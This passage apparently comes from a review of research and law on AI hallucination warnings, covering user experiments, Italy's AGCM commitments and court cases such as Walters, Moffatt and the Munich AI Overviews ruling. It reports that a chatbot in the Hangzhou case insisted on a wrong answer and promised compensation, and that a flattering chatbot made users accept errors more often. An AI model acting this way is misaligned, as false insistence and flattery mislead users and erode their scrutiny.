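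General warnings may still help by making people look more closely at the information they already have. This would explain why the warning worked in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, where someone could notice that neon green sounded odd, and why a reminder helped with logic questions that people could reason through. Closer attention would do little to expose a wrong birthday, which looks just like a right one. Nahar and colleagues similarly suggest that extra motivation helps only people who have the knowledge to use it.

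Other studies in the review fit this pattern. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between the model's perceived and actual accuracy. Spearing and colleagues instead tried to discredit AI as a source in general. People trusted AI less afterwards, but specific false statements influenced them as much as before.

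A cue also has to reflect uncertainty about the facts. The highlighting in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment marked individual words according to the model's uncertainty about wording. If "big" and "large" both fit a sentence, the model may give each a low probability even when it has little uncertainty about the fact. Readers who don't know this may distrust a correct sentence. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares meanings.

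Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted cues promising but limited. Some researchers assume that people will be more careful with types of content that are often wrong or have serious consequences, such as citations and medical advice. But no study in the review compared such content with less risky content in the same experiment.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Many of these experiments gave people no practical way to look things up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people use any website or chatbot while answering six questions, and tracked the pages they visited. The experiment's own chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, started with a wrong answer half the time. A button beside it opened a web search for the question.

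People still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. A warning or a link is unlikely to help people who never check unless it changes that habit.

The chatbot's answers contained working links, but these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. This suggests that a provider can't assume users will read the sources it cites, although people could easily have checked the answers with the search button instead.

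Participants tended to answer more accurately when they consulted another AI system, but not when they ran an ordinary web search. The choice of questions may partly explain this difference. The researchers picked questions on which web sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a search could seem to confirm the error. A search would probably work much better if the chatbot gave the wrong birthday for a well-known person.

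Half the participants used a friendlier chatbot, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". People agreed with its wrong answers more often than with those of the neutral version. Making a chatbot more likeable may therefore make its mistakes harder to catch, even if the facts in its answers stay the same.

These experiments also had higher error rates than ordinary use. Kim, Palod, Yazan and their co-authors all made the model wrong half the time, which let them collect plenty of data on wrong answers. But Li and colleagues' accuracy paradox depends on how much less people check as models improve, and none of these experiments tested that by varying the model's accuracy.

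The way researchers observe people also affects how careful they are. Participants in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, who thought aloud, clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main online experiment. Asking people to rate accuracy, or paying them a bonus for it, may similarly make them more careful than they would be at home.

Real conversations can go wrong in ways that tests with a single prepared answer can't reveal. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people had to decide what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. Some had help from a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models were from 2024, but a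 gap this large shows that a model's test score can't substitute for measuring its users' results.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded 77 people as they answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that sometimes gave them plausible misinformation. According to the review, people who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and started without first understanding the task. Some hesitated over the misinformation and then accepted it anyway, so they seem to have had doubts that they didn't act on, which their final answers alone would not have shown.

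Finally, most of these experiments were short. Kim and colleagues' experiment took a median of 15 minutes, and Bo, Wan and Anderson's took ten. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. A reminder that helped someone with two logic questions may have no effect after they have seen it under a thousand correct answers.

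## Have disclosure duties changed what providers build?

A duty to show a warning could make answers more reliable, even if users learn to ignore the warning, by pushing the provider to improve the model. The most direct evidence comes from Italy, where the competition authority, AGCM, investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI for telling consumers too little about hallucinations. On 30 April 2026 it announced that it had closed all three cases in return for commitments from the companies, without finding that any had broken the law.

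### DeepSeek's notices before and after

DeepSeek's chatbot already showed two notices when the case began in April 2025. AGCM (2025) considered the main one too vague, and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The new Italian texts, translated in the table, come from DeepSeek's list of commitments, *Formulario impegni* (2025).

| Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Below the box where users type | "Generated by AI, for reference only" | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." |
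| In answers about medicine, law or finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only" | "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy." |
| Sign-up page | No warning mentioned in the decision | The same warning as below the box |
| Terms of use, which describe hallucinations in more detail | English only | Italian as well, with a link from the banner |

DeepSeek's extra notice on sensitive topics is a clearer Italian version of one it already had. AGCM judged the main banner effective because of its language, visibility, use of the word "always" and explicit mention of inaccuracies. The authority cited no test of whether users caught more errors, and experiments on general warnings have found small effects or none.

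DeepSeek also promised to filter low-quality text out of its training data, train the model on questions and answers chosen to reduce hallucinations, penalise hallucinations during reinforcement learning, and have the model search the web and favour authoritative sources. But the company described much of this as work it had already done. For example, it had adjusted its training rewards, and users could already switch on web search, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan was new.

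AGCM did not require the repairs either. It wrote that the information measures alone were enough to meet its objection, and it welcomed the repairs as an extra. DeepSeek may have offered the repairs to make a settlement more likely, in which case the investigation somewhat influenced its engineering. But a company could apparently have closed the case by offering only better notices.

Mistral seems to have changed only what it tells users of its chatbot, Le Chat. It had disclosed the risk of errors in its terms of service and help centre, but AGCM, Italy's competition authority, objected that users were unlikely to see it there. *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists four groups of commitments, all about information, including a line in the chat window telling users that Le Chat may make mistakes. NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several companies'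 chatbots, agreed to explain that it doesn't combine or process their answers.

### No measurement after the promises

DeepSeek's commitments are now binding, and AGCM can fine the company up to €10 million for breaking them. DeepSeek had to report on its compliance within 90 days. A screenshot is enough to prove that a banner exists, but the promise to reduce hallucinations is much harder to check because the commitments contain no current error rate, target or set of test questions. DeepSeek could claim to have kept that promise even if its error rate fell only from 10% to 9.9%.

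According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the companies have added permanent disclaimers below their chat windows, while DeepSeek "agreed to invest in technology" to reduce the risk of hallucinations. The announcement gives no error rates from before or after. The Italian cases are therefore good evidence that a disclosure duty can change an interface, but they don't show whether it changed a model. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the DeepSeek decision doesn't directly bind other providers.

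### Warnings in court

A notice also affects what happens when someone sues over a false answer. In the five cases below, the companies used different kinds of information to argue that they shouldn't be liable.

| Case | What the company relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | Repeated warnings to the user | OpenAI won |
| A student's claim in the Hangzhou Internet Court, China | Warnings and safeguards against hallucinations | The provider won |
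| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia, February 2024 | The correct policy on another page of its site | The airline lost |
| A consumer group's claim in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, 12 May 2026 | Public awareness that AI makes mistakes, and accurate profiles on its site | The clinic lost, but may appeal |
| Two publishers' claim in Munich Regional Court I, Germany, 28 May 2026 | Links that let users check the answer | Google mostly lost |

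*Walters* is the clearest case of warnings helping a provider in court. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it as describing "actual facts". Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's claim that way. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), she noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about factual errors.

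However, Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He already knew that chatbots hallucinate, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. The ruling is therefore a weaker guide to a case like Holmen's, where a neighbour might believe the story.

Walters argued that OpenAI's repeated warnings to users that its statements are unreliable showed that it must know it is spreading false information, as Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports. But OpenAI could know that some answers were false without knowing that this one was. As a public figure, Walters had to show actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and the judge found that he hadn't.

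The Hangzhou case began when a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation. Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the court dismissed the claim because an AI system can't make a promise that binds its provider, the provider was not at fault, and the student had shown no actual harm. The court considered the provider's warnings and its safeguards against hallucinations when it assessed fault.

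### When correct information elsewhere is not enough

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, but a tribunal still ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal reasoned that a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a company's website is right and another is wrong.

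The Hamm court reasoned similarly. A chain of beauty clinics had a chatbot that described its two managing directors, doctors well known from social media, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither held that qualification. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the chain and has published the judgment. The chain argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and therefore check its answers. The court found no basis for this. It thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they see machines as less prone to error, and that the chain would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

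The clinic also argued in its defence that nobody could explain the error, and that the cause could have been the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these. The court held the clinic responsible anyway, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it communicated. So a claimant may be able to win without showing how the model produced the answer, at least when a business's own chatbot misleads its customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this ruling and another recent one as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a website.

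The clinic did change its chatbot after receiving a warning letter in April 2025. It switched the chatbot off, set it to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to remove that word from its answers. Because these changes were easy, the court reasoned that the clinic could have made them before launch. But the clinic was responding to a legal threat over a false statement, and had never been accused of failing to disclose that its chatbot could be wrong. The filter was also crude, since it stopped the chatbot from using the word even for the current or former doctors whom the clinic had advertised as specialists.

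### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In the Munich case, a Google AI Overview associated two publishing companies with subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently after mixing them up with other businesses. The regional court (LG München I, 2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those businesses, and it held Google directly responsible for the overview as Google's own statement.

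Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally free its publisher from liability. It added that the overview was a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The overview would also lose much of its value if users had to open every link.

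A warning might therefore help. Google could add a prominent notice to each overview and argue that users now do have a reason to check. The court's other reasons would still apply, but a notice costs so little that a company might well try it first.

The overview changed after the publishers complained, but it isn't clear whether the complaint caused the change. A later version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, and Google said that machine learning had revised the text. The publishers said that a search eight days after their first letter still produced much the same accusations, and the court found that Google hadn't compared the overview with its sources even after the complaint.

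German law on this point is unsettled. Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial statements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court thought users understood that the summaries came from other websites. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly conflict, but the courts disagreed sharply about what an ordinary user understands. The Hamm judgment wasn't final either as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

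### How a warning can weaken the reason to fix errors

Suppose a repair costs a provider €2 million and would prevent 100,000 false answers, each of which costs it €30 on average in legal claims. The repair saves €3 million, so it is worth making. Now suppose a warning defeats 80% of the claims. The same repair would save only €600,000, and the provider would do better to leave the errors in place. In general, if the repair costs $K$ and prevents $M$ false answers, each false answer costs the provider $\ell$ without a warning, and the warning removes a share $s$ of that cost, the repair pays for itself only if

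$$M\,\ell\,(1-s) > K$$

On this argument, a duty to warn could make output less reliable than no duty, because the provider would get legal protection by adding a line of text. OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, credited their victory in *Walters* partly to the company's careful warnings. The firm has an interest in presenting it that way, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the claim.

But the courts considered more than warnings. The Hangzhou court also weighed the provider's safeguards, and in *Walters* the judge relied on unrebutted expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. If a warning protects only providers that have also made reasonable repairs, the provider in the example loses its protection by skipping the repair. It would again face €3 million in claims, so the repair would be worth its cost.

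This reply works only if courts can tell reasonable safeguards from token ones. Neither court set an error rate that the provider had to meet. A judge who hears that a company filters its training data and uses web search doesn't learn how well those measures work. DeepSeek could have listed most of the same measures in its defence before it made any promises to AGCM. The judge would also need error rates and the company's internal records, as with a duty of truth.

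### What providers publish and what they leave out

Some providers already publish error rates without a legal duty, usually in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on a test of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. Publishing these rates didn't stop OpenAI from releasing two models that did worse on this test, although the bad publicity may have made the problem more urgent.

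The card for GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and reported that its reasoning version had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply five days before the release. This timing is weak evidence that the law caused the improvement, because OpenAI had been developing GPT-5 for much longer and the EU's documentation form has no field for an error rate.

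The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies covered. The scores do not reflect the models' accuracy or hallucination rates, so a company could raise its score by publishing poor results.

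In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma and colleagues found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that contained a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. They counted disclaimers in the answers themselves, so the figures exclude any permanent notice below the chat window.

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told O'Donnell, for *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust and increase use. He also objects to making users judge the answers, because this frees companies from the obligation to give correct advice. Bringing the disclaimers back would address his first criticism, but it would also return the job of checking to users, which is what he objects to in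 the second.

Providers largely stopped adding medical disclaimers when they were free to decide, while AGCM got DeepSeek to commit to a clearer disclaimer. This suggests that disclosure duties affect what providers disclose, but it doesn't show whether the medical answers became more accurate.

### Court rules and invented citations

Courts have also imposed duties on people who use chatbots. In May 2023, after two New York lawyers had filed a brief with cases invented by ChatGPT, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for any part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against traditional legal sources. Other judges adopted their own rules, and some required only that lawyers disclose their use of AI. A lawyer can comply with a disclosure-only rule without reading any of the cases the brief cites.

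Invented citations have kept coming. A database run by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed about 120 court decisions dealing with AI hallucinations in May 2025 and more than 500 that November. It would be easy to conclude that the rules have failed, but the number of known cases depends on several things at once:

$$C = N \cdot u \cdot h \cdot d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings, $u$ is the share written with AI, $h$ is the share of those that contain an invented citation, and $d$ is the share of those that someone detects and a court mentions. The figures below are invented.

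| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Written with AI | 10% | 40% |
| Of those, containing an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Of those, detected | 20% | 40% |
| Known cases | 20 | 80 |

In this example, filings written with AI become half as likely to contain an invented case, but the number of known incidents quadruples. The rule could have helped a great deal, or better models could have caused the whole improvement. A falling count could also be misleading, since judges might only have stopped mentioning the problem. Many cases in Charlotin's database also involve people without a lawyer, and a rule for lawyers may not cover them.

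### How to test a disclosure duty

No study appears to have compared error rates before and after a disclosure duty began. Court filings would be a good place to start, because many are public and software can look up most of the cases they cite. Researchers could draw random samples of filings from courts that adopted a rule and from similar courts that didn't, covering periods before and after the rule. They would then check every citation, including those that no judge had questioned. If $e$ is the share of filings with an invented citation, the estimated effect of the rule is

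$$\Delta = (e_{\text{rule, after}} - e_{\text{rule, before}}) - (e_{\text{no rule, after}} - e_{\text{no rule, before}})$$

Suppose the share fell from 0.5% to 0.4% in courts with the rule and rose from 0.5% to 0.7% in the others. The rule's estimated effect is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 percentage points. Comparing the two groups accounts for rising AI use and better models, provided these would have affected both groups equally. That might not be true if courts adopted the rule because they already had more trouble than others, so researchers should check that the two groups followed similar trends for some time beforehand.

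The samples would have to be large, because invented citations are rare. If 0.5% of filings in one group and 0.25% in another contained them, researchers would need about 9,400 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The design above compares how much the rate changes in each group, so it would need roughly twice as many filings from each group in each period. That is too many to check by hand, but software could check them and people could review the citations it couldn't find.

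Testing a provider is harder. DeepSeek releases the weights of its models, so researchers could put the same questions to versions from before and after its commitments. They would have to keep the questions secret so that the company couldn't train on them, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They could then compare the change with changes in models from similar developers that had made no such commitments. But because only one company is under the commitments, researchers couldn't rule out that its next model had improved for some other reason.

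A regulator could get a stronger answer by introducing a duty in stages. It might require 100 providers of similar products to publish their rates of right and wrong answers, and choose 50 by lottery to start a year early. The lottery would make the two groups similar on average, including in how quickly their models were already improving. An independent laboratory would test all 100 products at the start and end of that year. If the 50 early publishers reduced their errors more than the others, the duty would be the likely cause. The EU's accuracy declarations for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027 without such a lottery, but researchers still have a year to measure those systems before the duty begins.
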